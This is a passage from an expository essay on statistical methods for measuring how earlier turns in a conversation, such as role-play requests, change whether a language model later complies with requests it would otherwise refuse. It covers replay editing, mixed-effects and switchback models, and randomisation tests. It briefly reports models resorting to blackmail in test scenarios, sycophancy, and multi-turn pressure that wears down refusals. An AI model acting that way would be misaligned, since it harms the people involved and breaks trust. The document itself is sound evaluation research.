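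Another way to change the history is to let a different model write it. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. One model wrote every reply except the last, and the other wrote the last. The baseline was a fresh conversation in which the second model wrote every reply, so the conversations were not selected for failures.

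On a benchmark of questions about a passage, the switch changed the final answer's score by up to about four points in either direction. The passage stayed in the history throughout, so the model could have ignored the earlier answers and checked the text. In 16 of the 72 pairings of different models, the effect's 95% interval excluded zero, when chance would produce about four. On a benchmark of accumulating instructions, effects ranged from −8 to +13 points. The largest gain came when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. That result is harder to interpret because, according to the researchers, the score partly reflects how well the first model followed the earlier instructions.

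### The user who doesn't react

A replay that keeps the recorded user messages leaves out any effect that earlier turns have by changing what the user writes next. In one conversation that Huang and colleagues collected, the user asks for references and then writes that the second one is not working. If the tester has replaced the list with a placeholder, there is no second reference, and a real user would have written something else.

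Mediation research separates the routes by which a treatment acts. Here the treatment is the loaded turn, and the mediator is the user's later messages. Let M₀ be the messages the user would send after the neutral turn and M₁ those they would send after the loaded turn. *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (2015) defines the natural direct effect as the difference in outcome with and without treatment when the mediator takes its untreated value in both cases. This is the effect of the loaded turn with M₀ held fixed. The indirect effect is the change in outcome when M₁ replaces M₀ after a loaded turn. In people, nobody can observe the outcome of a treatment combined with the mediator value that would have occurred without it. A tester can produce this outcome in a replay by sending M₀ after the loaded turn.

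Suppose role-play encourages the user to press harder, and the compliance rates are as follows.

| Message at turn two | User's later messages | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | M₀ | 0.20 |
| Loaded | M₀ | 0.30 |
| Neutral | M₁ | 0.25 |
| Loaded | M₁ | 0.60 |

A tester who inserted the loaded turn into recorded neutral conversations would find an effect of 0.10, while one who removed it from recorded loaded conversations would find 0.35. Both are direct effects, and they differ because the loaded turn has a larger effect when the user presses harder. Including the user's reaction, the turn's effect is 0.60 − 0.20, or 0.40. Mediation researchers call this the total effect, but it covers only one loaded turn.

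The tester should hold the user's messages fixed to find out whether text already in the history changes how the model answers, but predicting how often a persistent user will succeed requires the whole effect, including changes in what the user says next. Replay can measure the whole effect only with a simulated user, because recorded people can't respond to the edit. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This is only mildly reassuring, because they were predicting how common misbehaviour would be, not measuring the effect of a particular turn.

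### Histories the model would never write

Editing the model's replies can also create a history that would never occur. In one case where its earlier replies had been replaced with unrelated text, GPT-5.2 apologised that they were "unrelated garbage text". A series of replies containing only "Acknowledged" is less strange, but a capable model still wouldn't normally answer a maths problem that way.

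Models can sometimes tell that their side of a conversation has been changed. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into a model's side of the conversation that contradicted its usual preferences, such as a fake earlier answer preferring blockbuster games to indie games. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the method, and never denied writing its real replies. With fake earlier answers, it returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases without identifying the insertion. Models that were only asked to continue a conversation almost never remarked on replaced text, so a tester can't rely on the model to mention it.

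An artificial edit may also understate how much the original text mattered. *Thought Branches* (2025) changed sentences in models' written reasoning in scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other models had little effect, and the model often ignored or quickly overwrote them. Sentences the model wrote itself when resuming from the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. This evidence concerns reasoning within a reply, but the same could happen with earlier turns. A tester could have the model write the earlier reply several times and compare what follows each version. This comparison is more natural than one using an artificial edit, but it is less precise because the versions may differ in more than the suspected feature.

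The objection is much weaker when the tester changes a user message, because a user could plausibly send either the role-play request or the request to summarise a weather report. The tester should then have the model write a new reply to whichever message it gets, so that every reply in both histories is the model's own. If the tester kept the old reply, the model would appear to answer the weather request by agreeing to play a character.

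The software used to replay a conversation can introduce differences beyond the intended edit. Wang and colleagues found that a common testing tool had added hidden tags to some saved replies when it reloaded them, and that removing the tags changed how often models disowned the text. Running the edited and unedited versions through the same software keeps such tags from appearing in only one.

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and restoring the conversation doesn't restore those files. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools, with access to the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge that saw the real and simulated versions side by side picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, the figure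 was 11.6%. A tester replaying an agent's work would need to restore the state outside the conversation before each run, edited or unedited, or the second run would start with files that the first had already changed.

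## The case for modelling the dependence between turns

Replay only works if the tester can restore conversations and run them again. A tester who has only the finished transcripts, or who can't restore an agent's files, can instead write an equation for how each turn depends on the ones before it. Fitting the equation uses every reply, which makes the estimates more precise. The tester can then calculate how often the AI would comply in cases that nobody observed, such as after 50 loaded messages or on a topic outside the test.

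### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the effect of a loaded message while allowing some conversations and some questions to produce more compliance than others. For yes/no scores, one version is:

log[p/(1 − p)] = α + βWₜ + λYₜ₋₁ + u + v

Here p is the chance that the AI complies at turn t, Wₜ is 1 if the message is loaded, and Yₜ₋₁ is the score one turn earlier. Each conversation has its own term, u, and each item (the particular question or request) has its own term, v. The equation uses the logarithm of the odds to keep p between 0 and 1. The tester assumes that the u values and the v values each follow a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates each curve's width. An item with few replies therefore gets an estimate close to the average. This is called partial pooling.

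Differences between items can be large. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth, and reuses each item under five kinds of pressure. The variance between items is 2.745 and the remaining variance is 3.29, so differences between items account for 45% of the total. If an average item had a 50% chance of producing sycophancy, an item one standard deviation above it would have an 84% chance.

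*Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional and distressed users, includes a term for each conversation and one for each user persona. These terms treat turn 2 as equally related to turn 3 and turn 20. The λ term adds a link between neighbouring turns. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) uses a similar link between a user's successive messages, predicting whether the next will be constructive from the state of the previous one.

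The fitted equation also gives the total effect. Suppose α = −1.5, β = 0.8 and λ = 1.2 in a conversation where u and v are zero. The chances of compliance are:

| Previous reply | Neutral message | Loaded message |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 18% | 33% |
| Complied | 43% | 62% |

Loading only the present message adds 15 or 20 points to the compliance rate. Loading every message adds more, because each compliant reply makes the next one more likely. The long-run compliance rate is the chance of moving from refusal to compliance, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of moving back. This is 0.332/(0.332 + 0.378), or 47%, when every message is loaded and 24% when every message is neutral, so the total effect is 23 points.

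In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to right and wrong answers. They asked maths questions and then repeated a prompt such as "Think again" for nine turns. They used 80% of the questions to estimate how often the AI switched from right to wrong and from wrong to right, then predicted its accuracy on the other 20%. With "Think again", the predictions for turn ten were off by 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A very simple equation can therefore predict accuracy in conversations it wasn't fitted to, at least when the new questions come from the same dataset and the follow-up prompt stays the same.

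### Models with a hidden state

The previous score is a crude summary of a conversation, because an AI can refuse a request while already playing the character it was asked to play. A state model adds an unobserved variable for the condition the conversation is in. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, use a hidden Markov model, which has two parts:

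P(Zₜ₊₁ = s′ | Zₜ = s) = A(s, s′)

P(Yₜ = 1 | Zₜ = s, task type j) = θ(j, s)

The first line gives the chance of moving from state s to state s′ between tasks. The second gives the chance of success on a task of type j in state s. Everything earlier in the session affects later outcomes only through the present state. The researchers choose the number of states by checking how well the model predicts outcomes that were not used to fit it. Their results on sessions they built from benchmark questions suggest that ignoring the dependence can make reliability estimates overconfident, because failures cluster.

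Their hidden state changes by chance alone. To study carryover, a tester has to let each turn move the state. A simple version for a graded score is:

Yₜ = a + 0.10Wₜ + 0.40Sₜ

Sₜ₊₁ = 0.5Sₜ + 0.5Wₜ

A loaded message and its reply move S halfway towards 1, and a neutral turn moves it halfway towards 0. If every message is loaded, S approaches 1 and the score approaches a + 0.50, whereas the score approaches a if none is. The total effect is therefore 0.50, of which only 0.10 is immediate.

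### Discarding the turns after a switch

In this example, the influence of a past message halves every turn but never reaches zero. This violates Bojinov and colleagues' assumption that carryover ends after a fixed number of turns. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, assume instead that the influence shrinks by at least some constant proportion each period. They wrote about online marketplaces such as ride-hailing, so using their method here applies it to a different setting.

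Suppose the tester tosses a coin to make each block of six turns loaded or neutral, then compares the average scores of the two kinds of block. Messages from before a block still influence its first few replies, so the comparison captures only part of the total effect.

| Turn in the block | Share of old influence left | Shortfall from the total effect of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.20 |
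| 3 | 1/4 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 1/32 | 0.0125 |

If the tester uses all six turns, the estimate averages 0.37. If the tester discards the first three, only an eighth of the old influence remains at turn four, and the estimate averages 0.47. Hu and Wager call the discarded turns a burn-in period. The tester doesn't have to observe the state or write an equation for it.

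Burn-in also changes how quickly a longer experiment improves the estimate. To halve the typical error, an experiment has to be four times as long if there is no carryover, but eight times as long if there is fading carryover and no burn-in, even with the best block length. Burn-in nearly restores the faster rate if the effect is about the same in the discarded periods as in the others. If it isn't, discarding them introduces another bias. Hu and Wager therefore also propose an estimator that keeps a block's early periods whenever the coin gave that block the same result as the previous one. It counts these periods about twice to make up for the early periods it drops from other blocks.

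All this depends on how fast the influence fades. If it shrank by only 10% a turn, 73% would remain after three turns, and the estimate with burn-in would average 0.24, less than half the true effect. A longer experiment would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this bias. Hu and Wager state that their assumption rules out cases where early actions have effects that persist or accumulate, and they acknowledge that the rate of fading may be hard to estimate from data. Whether the influence fades at all in AI conversations is an open empirical question.

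### How often to switch

*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (Wen, Shi and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) treats a ride-hailing experiment as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which each action earns a reward and changes the state in which the next action is taken. A company compares two dispatch policies over many days, and the researchers assume that the days are independent. The company can switch policies within a day, or keep one policy all day and alternate between days. In a conversation test, days would be conversations and the periods within a day would be turns, so the all-day design resembles randomising whole conversations.

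Autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring turns to have similar random errors, is a reason to switch often between loaded and neutral messages. Suppose the errors at two turns each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If both messages are loaded, their errors add, giving a variance of 3. If one is loaded and the other neutral, the comparison subtracts one error from the other, and the difference has a variance of 1. If an AI is unusually compliant throughout a conversation, that distorts the estimate less when the conversation contains both kinds of message.

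Carryover is a reason to switch less often. If the tester switches at every turn, no reply follows a long run of loaded messages, so the tester has to extrapolate from mixed histories. Wen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the advantage of switching within the day. The bound is mainly a term for autocorrelation minus a term proportional to the strength of carryover. In their simulations, based on two ride-hailing datasets of 40 days each, frequent switching gave the smallest errors when the new policy had no effect or raised income by 2%, with half of the increase coming through carryover. When the policy raised income by 15%, keeping one policy all day was better.

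They advise switching at every period only if carryover is weak and errors are positively correlated. A tester who expects strong carryover should therefore randomise whole conversations, even when planning to analyse them with a state model.

In the simulations, the reinforcement-learning estimators consistently beat both the run-based estimator of Bojinov and colleagues and the burn-in estimator. One of the reinforcement-learning estimators fits two linear equations, like those for Y and S above, by ordinary regression and adds up the immediate and delayed effects. But it used measurements of the state, which in the ride-hailing data were the number of ride requests and the drivers' time online. There is no agreed way to measure the state of a conversation, so the advantage may not carry over.

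### Persistence in 20-turn conversations

*Old Habits Die Hard* fits a two-state chain to conversations with language models. For each of three open models and six datasets, the researchers ran 100 conversations of 20 turns and marked whether each reply showed a behaviour (hallucination, refusal or sycophancy). They then estimated the probability that a reply shows the behaviour if the previous one did, and the probability that it doesn't if the previous one didn't. The two probabilities sum to 1 if the previous reply doesn't help predict the next. The sum averaged 1.31 and was highest for refusal, at 1.57 and 1.59 on two datasets. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, tested only for hallucination and sycophancy, had sums between 0.99 and 1.40.

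If the chain model is right, subtracting 1 gives the share of influence that survives each turn. For refusal that share is nearly 0.6, so about a fifth of the influence would remain after three turns. It may fade more slowly than this, because replies two and three turns back still helped to predict the next one.

However, the researchers had sorted the questions so that neighbours were similar, and a run of similar questions can produce a run of refusals even if the AI ignores its history. When they shuffled the questions, the average sum fell to 1.06. They conclude that carryover needs a coherent topic, but the sum would also have fallen if similarity between neighbouring questions had caused most of the persistence.

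A further check on one model, Llama-3.1, separates the two explanations better. The researchers compared answers to the same question after a reply with the behaviour and after a reply without it. The sums for refusal were then only 1.17 and 1.05, and those for hallucination were both 1.03. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier averages over three models, but they suggest that similar questions account for much of the persistence in refusal. The v term in a mixed-effects model is meant to absorb such differences between items. The researchers say their work does not strictly demonstrate causality.

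### Which conversations the answer covers

Random assignment supports conclusions about the conversations in the experiment, but developers usually want to know about future conversations. Two government bodies have proposed using hierarchical models to generalise beyond the cases tested in AI evaluations, though only for evaluations made up of separate questions, not successive turns.

NIST's *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (generalised accuracy). Two AI models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The publication it describes, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), applied mixed-effects models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed-effects models gave narrower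 intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did, but NIST acknowledges that they need more assumptions, only some of which an evaluator can check.

The UK AI Security Institute's framework aims at future evaluations of the same AI model, including items beyond those tested. In Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, the simplest version is:

log[pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)] = dⱼ, where dⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

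Each domain j, such as coding, has its own success rate pⱼ, and these rates vary around a common mean μ with spread σ. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of coding tasks and 84% of reasoning tasks right. Two domains are too few to estimate σ well, so a prediction for a third would depend heavily on what the analyst assumed about σ beforehand.

A tester who adapts these models to carryover has to let both the general level of compliance and the effect of the loaded turn vary between topics. In the first equation, that means replacing β with β + b, where b differs by topic. Suppose the true effects on 20 randomly chosen topics have a standard deviation of 20 points. The estimate of the average effect over all such topics then has a standard error of at least 20/√20, or 4.5 points, however many conversations the tester runs on each topic. An equation with only u and v omits this variation,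 so it will understate the uncertainty about new topics.

Statisticians who rely on random assignment object that a wrong model gives wrong answers with too little uncertainty, as in the example where influence fades by 10% a turn. Checking that the model predicts well only partly protects against this. If similar questions are grouped together, a chain fitted to them could predict the next refusal well even though the carryover it estimates comes from the similarity of neighbouring questions.

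Defenders of modelling reply that randomisation alone doesn't justify conclusions about new conversations. Hu and Wager make this point about their own method. An experiment run in December measures the effect in December, and a claim about July needs further assumptions. This is correct, but a mixed-effects model doesn't make hand-picked scenarios representative. If a tester invented all 20 topics, the model generalises only to topics the tester might have invented. Drawing topics at random from real use would support a claim about real users better than a more elaborate model would.

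A tester can also use a model without assuming it is correct, by making the fitted β the statistic in a randomisation test and refitting the equation for every redraw of the messages. The test is more likely to detect a real effect if the equation describes the conversations well, and may miss one if the equation is wrong. In either case, the false-positive rate under the sharp null is at most 5%.

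## Whether to test for no effect at all or for no average effect

That 5% guarantee covers only the sharp null, under which the loaded turn changes no conversation's score. Someone deciding whether to release a model usually cares more about the average null, under which the loaded turn leaves the overall compliance rate unchanged, even if it changes individual conversations. Fisher's test gives an exact answer about the sharp null, while Neyman's method addresses the average null approximately. Statisticians have argued since 1935 about which is more useful.

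### The 1935 exchange

The dispute began when Neyman presented a paper on farm experiments to the Royal Statistical Society. He wanted to know whether crop varieties differed in average yield over a whole field. For that purpose it was "immaterial whether any two varieties react a little differently" to the soil in different places. Neyman accepted Fisher's usual test for randomised blocks, where each block of land contains one randomly placed plot of every variety. But Neyman suspected that the test would too often find differences between varieties with the same average yield in a Latin square, where every variety appears once in each row and column.

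Fisher replied angrily that Neyman had misunderstood the purpose of the test. But he conceded that Neyman's question might be "more important than the one I have proposed and attempted to answer", and declined to argue the point.

Sabbaghi and Rubin (2014), in *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences*, found that Neyman's algebra left out a term for varieties responding differently to different parts of the field. With the term restored, Neyman's own criterion suggests that the test rejects too rarely in randomised blocks and could err in either direction in a Latin square. The criterion is also unreliable, because it compares the averages of two quantities, while the false-positive rate depends on their whole distribution. They construct a four-by-four Latin square that meets the criterion exactly but in which the test never rejects. Fisher was the only discussant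 to point to a wrong equation, but he did not say what was missing from it.

The calculations of 1935 therefore settle very little, and Fisher and Neyman never resolved the remaining questions together. Fienberg and Tanur (1996), in *Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, argue that their quarrel is partly why research on experiments separated from research on surveys.

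Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, doubts that the sharp null should be named after Fisher. On Bailey's reading, Fisher assumed that a treatment adds the same amount to the outcome of every plot. The two nulls are then equivalent, because a constant effect that averages zero must be zero for every plot. That assumption may be reasonable for crop yields, but it rarely holds for yes/no compliance scores, so AI testers can't rely on it to avoid choosing between the nulls.

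### Eight conversations whose effects cancel

Suppose a role-play request makes a model comply with four requests about software that it would otherwise refuse. In four conversations about medicine, the same role-play makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise have met.

| Conversations | Score after loaded turn | Score after neutral turn | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (software) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
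| 5 to 8 (medicine) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The sharp null is false in all eight conversations, but the average null is true. A tester who gives the loaded turn to four of them at random will see no difference between the arms in any of the 70 possible draws. For example, if the draw picks three software conversations and one medical one, the model complies in three of the four loaded conversations. In the neutral arm, it refuses in the one software conversation and complies in the three medical ones, so the rate is also three out of four. Splawa-Neyman's 1923 variance formula covers this case. If the yields of two crop varieties are equally variable and perfectly negatively correlated, the difference between their observed averages has no variance.

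The difference in means therefore has no power here, and neither does any other statistic that uses only the number of compliant conversations in each arm. Running 800 conversations with the same pattern would not help. The tester needs to use information recorded before the assignment, such as the topic. Suppose the tester loads two conversations on each topic and adds the absolute differences in compliance within each topic. The result is 2, the maximum possible. Four of the 36 possible assignments give a result that large, so the p-value is 0.111. A tester who had predicted the direction of both differences in advance would get 1/36, or 0.028. With 16 conversations, eight per topic, even the test that ignores direction gives a p-value of 0.0008. A tester who searches for the most revealing grouping after seeing the scores has to repeat the whole search in every redraw.

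Graded scores can also reveal cancelling effects, because the loaded turn may change how spread out the scores are. Suppose all eight conversations would score 0.5 after the neutral turn, while the loaded turn would raise four to 0.9 and lower the other four to 0.1. If the tester measures each score's distance from 0.5, the average distance is 0.4 in the loaded arm and zero in the neutral arm, whichever four conversations are drawn for the loaded turn, so the p-value is always 1/70, or 0.014. A two-sided test of the difference in means would give a p-value below 0.05 in only two of the 70 draws. Where replay is possible, the tester can see opposite effects directly by running each conversation with both histories.

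### When an exact test misleads about the average

A test can also produce the opposite error, rejecting when the average has not changed. Suppose a grader scores how harmful each reply is, and the loaded turn doubles each conversation's distance from the average score. This makes cautious replies more cautious and harmful replies more harmful, so the average stays the same but the variance rises from 1 to 4.

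The tester gives the loaded turn to 20 conversations out of 100. The individual effects have a variance of 1, so by Neyman's formula the true variance of the difference in means is:

4/20 + 1/80 − 1/100 = 0.2025

Fisher's test reshuffles all 100 scores together, as the sharp null allows. The pooled scores have a variance of about (20 × 4 + 80 × 1)/100, or 1.6, so the variance of the difference across redraws is only:

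1.6/20 + 1.6/80 = 0.10

At the 5% level, the test rejects when the difference exceeds 1.96 × √0.10, or 0.62. That is only 1.38 true standard deviations, so chance produces a difference that large about 17% of the time. The outcome depends heavily on which arm is larger.

| Loaded conversations (variance 4) | Neutral conversations (variance 1) | True variance | Variance in redraws | Rejections of a true average null |
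|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.2025 | 0.10 | 17% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 4% |
| 80 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.2125 | 0.3% |

The sharp null is false in all three rows, so rejecting it is correct, but it would be a mistake to report that the loaded turn makes replies more harmful on average.

The variance formulas behind these figures come from *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2014). One of its simulations resembles the last row, with 70 of 100 units in the more variable arm. Neyman's method rejected its null hypothesis in 70 of 1,000 random assignments. Fisher's test rejected its own in only eight, even though the treatment did change individual outcomes.

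Even with equal arms, Ding found 15 assignments in 1,000 where Neyman's method rejected and Fisher's test did not, and none where the reverse happened. This seems paradoxical because having no effect at all implies having no average effect. It happens because a real difference between the arms also spreads out the pooled scores, which makes Fisher's redraws more variable and the observed difference less unusual. According to Bailey, the statistician George Barnard described a similar paradox in a letter to Fisher in 1955.

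The risk of a misleading rejection is much smaller when each conversation has one yes/no score, as in most safety tests. The average of a yes/no score determines its variance. At a compliance rate of 30%, for example, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If the two arms have equal averages, they also have equal variances, so Fisher's test is safe for the average null in large samples, even when the arms differ in size. This no longer holds if the tester scores ten replies per conversation and analyses their average, because that average is a graded score.

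For small experiments with yes/no scores, the tester can check the average null exactly. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (Wu and Ding, 2018) describes an existing method that tries every way of filling in the missing scores that fits both the data and the null, and keeps the largest p-value. In the earlier example, where the model complied in three of four loaded conversations and none of four neutral ones, the possible p-values are 5/70, 2/70 and 1/70. The largest is 0.071, the same as for the sharp null. When there are many unknowns, the method needs a lot of computation and can lose power.

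### Studentised tests

Wu and Ding's own solution keeps the reshuffling but changes the statistic. The tester divides the difference in means by Neyman's standard error:

t = τ̂ / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

This is called studentising. The tester recalculates both the difference and the standard error in every redraw, then compares the size of the observed t with the sizes of the redrawn values. In the example with 20 loaded conversations, Neyman's estimator averages 4/20 + 1/80, or 0.2125, slightly more than the true variance of 0.2025. The variance of the observed t is therefore about 0.95, while the redrawn values have a variance of about 1. The test rejects a true null hypothesis of no average effect about 4.5% of the time instead of 17%.

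Wu and Ding prove that this works generally in large samples, as long as extreme scores don't dominate. Because Neyman's variance estimator is conservative, the observed t varies no more than the t values from redrawn assignments. The test also remains exact for the sharp null at any sample size, which makes it a better default than the plain difference in means. With 20 conversations, though, only the sharp-null guarantee is secure.

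Using arms of equal size also protects a comparison of two arms, but Wu and Ding show that it does not protect a single test comparing three or more. A tester should use equal arms where possible and studentise anyway.

Liu and Zhong adapt the method to switchback experiments in which each block is longer than the carryover horizon. Suppose a long-running agent works through 100 blocks of ten tasks, with a coin toss before each block and a horizon of four tasks. The tester drops the first four tasks in each block and keeps the other six. One test uses the average total effect over all six positions. A second test uses the six positions jointly, and can detect loaded text that raises compliance at the fifth task and lowers it at the tenth, even if the two effects cancel in the average. However, it still averages each position across blocks, so opposite effects in different blocks can cancel.

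For J blocks with average scores Xⱼ, assignments Zⱼ and probabilities pⱼ of the loaded text, the variance estimate for the overall average is:

V̂ = (1/J²) Σ Xⱼ² [Zⱼ/pⱼ² + (1 − Zⱼ)/(1 − pⱼ)²]

With fair coins, the bracket equals 4 whichever way a coin falls, so V̂ is the same in every redraw and studentising doesn't change the p-value. Studentising matters when the probabilities differ from one half, much as it does with unequal arms in the simpler experiment. The guarantee again requires many blocks and a correct horizon.

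Liu and Zhong warn that the test can have low power when scores are large compared with the effect. If the agent's block scores are all near 0.9, the standard error with 100 blocks is about 2 × 0.9/√100, or 0.18, which is too large to detect an effect of 0.05. If the tester first subtracts a prediction of 0.9 from every score, as when randomising turns, and the differences are typically about 0.1, the standard error falls to 0.02.

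### An exact test with 65,536 assignments

In *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, Panossian (August 2026) reported an exact test of the sharp null on language models. Two GPT models read short accounts of five psychological theories and turned each into a small program. Panossian wanted to know whether the two models' programs would be more alike if the prompt presented the same statements as labelled instructions instead of connected prose.

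The experiment had 16 blocks, each with two sets of ten calls. One random bit per block decided which set received the instructions and which received the prose. Panossian sealed the analysis plan before taking the bits from a public source of random numbers. There were 320 calls but only 16 independent assignments, and the analysis correctly used 16. Panossian's sign-flip test went through all 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible assignments instead of sampling them.

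The result was negative, because the plan required the data to meet all 108 criteria and they met only 19. One main measure was how often the two models' programs for the same theory were closer to each other than to programs for other theories. It stayed near the chance level of 0.5 throughout, against a target of 0.80.

The other main measure was the distance between the two models' programs for the same theory. It fell clearly only in tests that changed two inputs at once. On the original scale, the reduction was 0.517, and 82 of the 65,536 assignments gave one at least that large, for a p-value of 0.00125. This was the only one of 20 tests to remain significant after correction for multiple testing. When Panossian replaced the programs' responses with ranks, the reduction was only 0.069, below the required minimum of 0.15, and the p-value was 0.028.

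Panossian states that this is not a test of an average effect. Rejecting the sharp null means that the format affected at least one of the 32 sets of calls, and the effect may have been in the opposite direction in some blocks. On the original scale, 14 of the 16 blocks favoured the instructions, which makes a broad effect on this measure more plausible than the p-value alone does.

Every call was independent and had no conversation history, so the study provides no evidence about carryover, but its design would transfer easily. A tester could pair conversations by topic, toss one coin per pair to decide which gets the loaded turn, and enumerate the assignments in the same way.

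### Choosing a null for a decision

The statistician Oscar Kempthorne, whom Sabbaghi and Rubin quote, argued in 1952 that the sharp null suits fundamental research, which aims to discover that effects differ and explain why. He thought the average null suited technological experiments on a particular batch of material. By the same reasoning, a researcher looking for any sign that history changes a model's behaviour should test the sharp null, with a statistic that can detect effects in opposite directions.

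A company choosing between two models for the same users will usually care about the total number of failures, so it should compare averages and report an interval. It may also want to know whether the loaded turn increases failures more in one model than in the other. Suppose compliance rises from 5% to 15% in one model and from 45% to 55% in the other. The increases are equal, but the variances range from about 0.05 to 0.25, so yes/no scores no longer guarantee equal variances. Wu and Ding recommend the studentised statistic for such comparisons.

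Averages are less useful when effects vary a lot. The statistician David Cox, whom Sabbaghi and Rubin also quote, warned in 1958 that it is then hazardous to extend an average to other units. In the example with cancelling effects, a company whose users all ask about software would be badly wrong to expect the average effect of zero.

Certifying that history is harmless is harder, because failing to reject either null may only mean the experiment was too small. It is better to test the hypothesis that the loaded turn raises compliance by at least some unacceptable amount, such as five percentage points, and to certify the model only if the test rejects it. Wu and Ding's method covers such hypotheses. If the true compliance rate is 10% in both arms, the tester needs about 445 conversations per arm for an 80% chance of rejecting at the 5% level.

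Even this could miss harm, because extra refusals about medicine could offset extra compliance about software. The share of conversations that the loaded turn switched from refusal to compliance can be no larger than the compliance rate after that turn. If the true rate is 1%, the loaded turn caused compliance in at most 1% of conversations. If the rate is 40% in both arms, it could have caused compliance in as many as 40%, even though the average effect is zero.

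## Evidence on whether the influence of earlier turns fades

A tester choosing between randomising turns and randomising whole conversations needs to know how long an earlier message affects replies. If a loaded message matters for only two turns, the tester can measure the total effect with a switchback experiment inside one conversation, discarding the first two replies of each block as burn-in. But if one loaded message permanently raises every later score by 0.20, replies in neutral blocks after the first loaded block are raised as much as those in loaded blocks. The comparison then shows almost no effect, however many replies the tester discards, and the tester needs a fresh conversation to get a score unaffected by the loaded message.

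An average over several replies can't distinguish these situations. In each pattern below, a single loaded message raises compliance by an average of ten percentage points over the next four replies.

| Pattern | Next reply | Two turns later | Three turns later | Four turns later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | 20 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Constant shift | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Growth | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |

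If the influence of earlier turns decays, waiting removes most of it. If the influence is constant, waiting makes no difference, and if it grows, waiting makes it worse. Growth is plausible if each lenient reply stays in the history and makes the next one more likely, although compliance can also rise in long adversarial conversations because the attacker learns from each reply.

Many studies vary the number of loaded turns instead of their distance from the target question, which can be misleading. In the state model described earlier, each loaded turn moves the hidden state halfway towards 1. Five loaded turns in a row take it 97% of the way, so 50 would have almost the same effect as five. Yet five neutral turns would then remove 97% of that effect.

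### Histories full of "yes" or "no"

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) varied the number of loaded turns. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for production, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared in a fresh conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments of other items. The verdicts in these histories were 90% "yes", 90% "no", or evenly split. Temkit repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 84,088 calls. Most of the data date from March 2026, and the models range from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to small open models such as Llama 3.2 3B.

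The score is the change in the share of answers that match the history's majority verdict, compared with a fresh conversation. For balanced histories, it is the change in the share of "no" answers. The scores averaged −0.054, which Temkit describes as a shift of about five percentage points towards "no". By the study's formula, though, a negative score after a mostly-"no" history means that "no" became less common. Converting all the scores to changes in the share of "yes" answers gives a different result.

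| History | Change in the share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | +11.3 points |
| Balanced | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +5.3 points |

Every kind of history made "yes" more common, by 8.9 points on average. This includes mostly-"no" histories, so the models were not simply copying the majority verdict. The five-point figure is smaller because it combines two negative scores with a positive one. In one example from the study, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" ten times out of ten in fresh conversations, but accepted it ten times out of ten after a mostly-"no" history.

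The average score was −0.129 for Llama 3.2 3B and −0.120 for GPT-4.1 Nano, but only about −0.04 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The shift was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 models, including Qwen3 4B, which had a positive average score.

An ordinary test treats the 8,387 scores as independent, although each item contributed about 133 of them. Scores for the same item had a correlation of only 0.066, but with 133 scores per item, this multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + 132 × 0.066, or 9.7. The 8,387 scores therefore carry about as much information as 870 independent ones. Temkit also resampled whole items, which gave an average shift of −0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of −0.21 to −0.13. This corrected interval excludes zero, but the one for content moderation alone just includes it.

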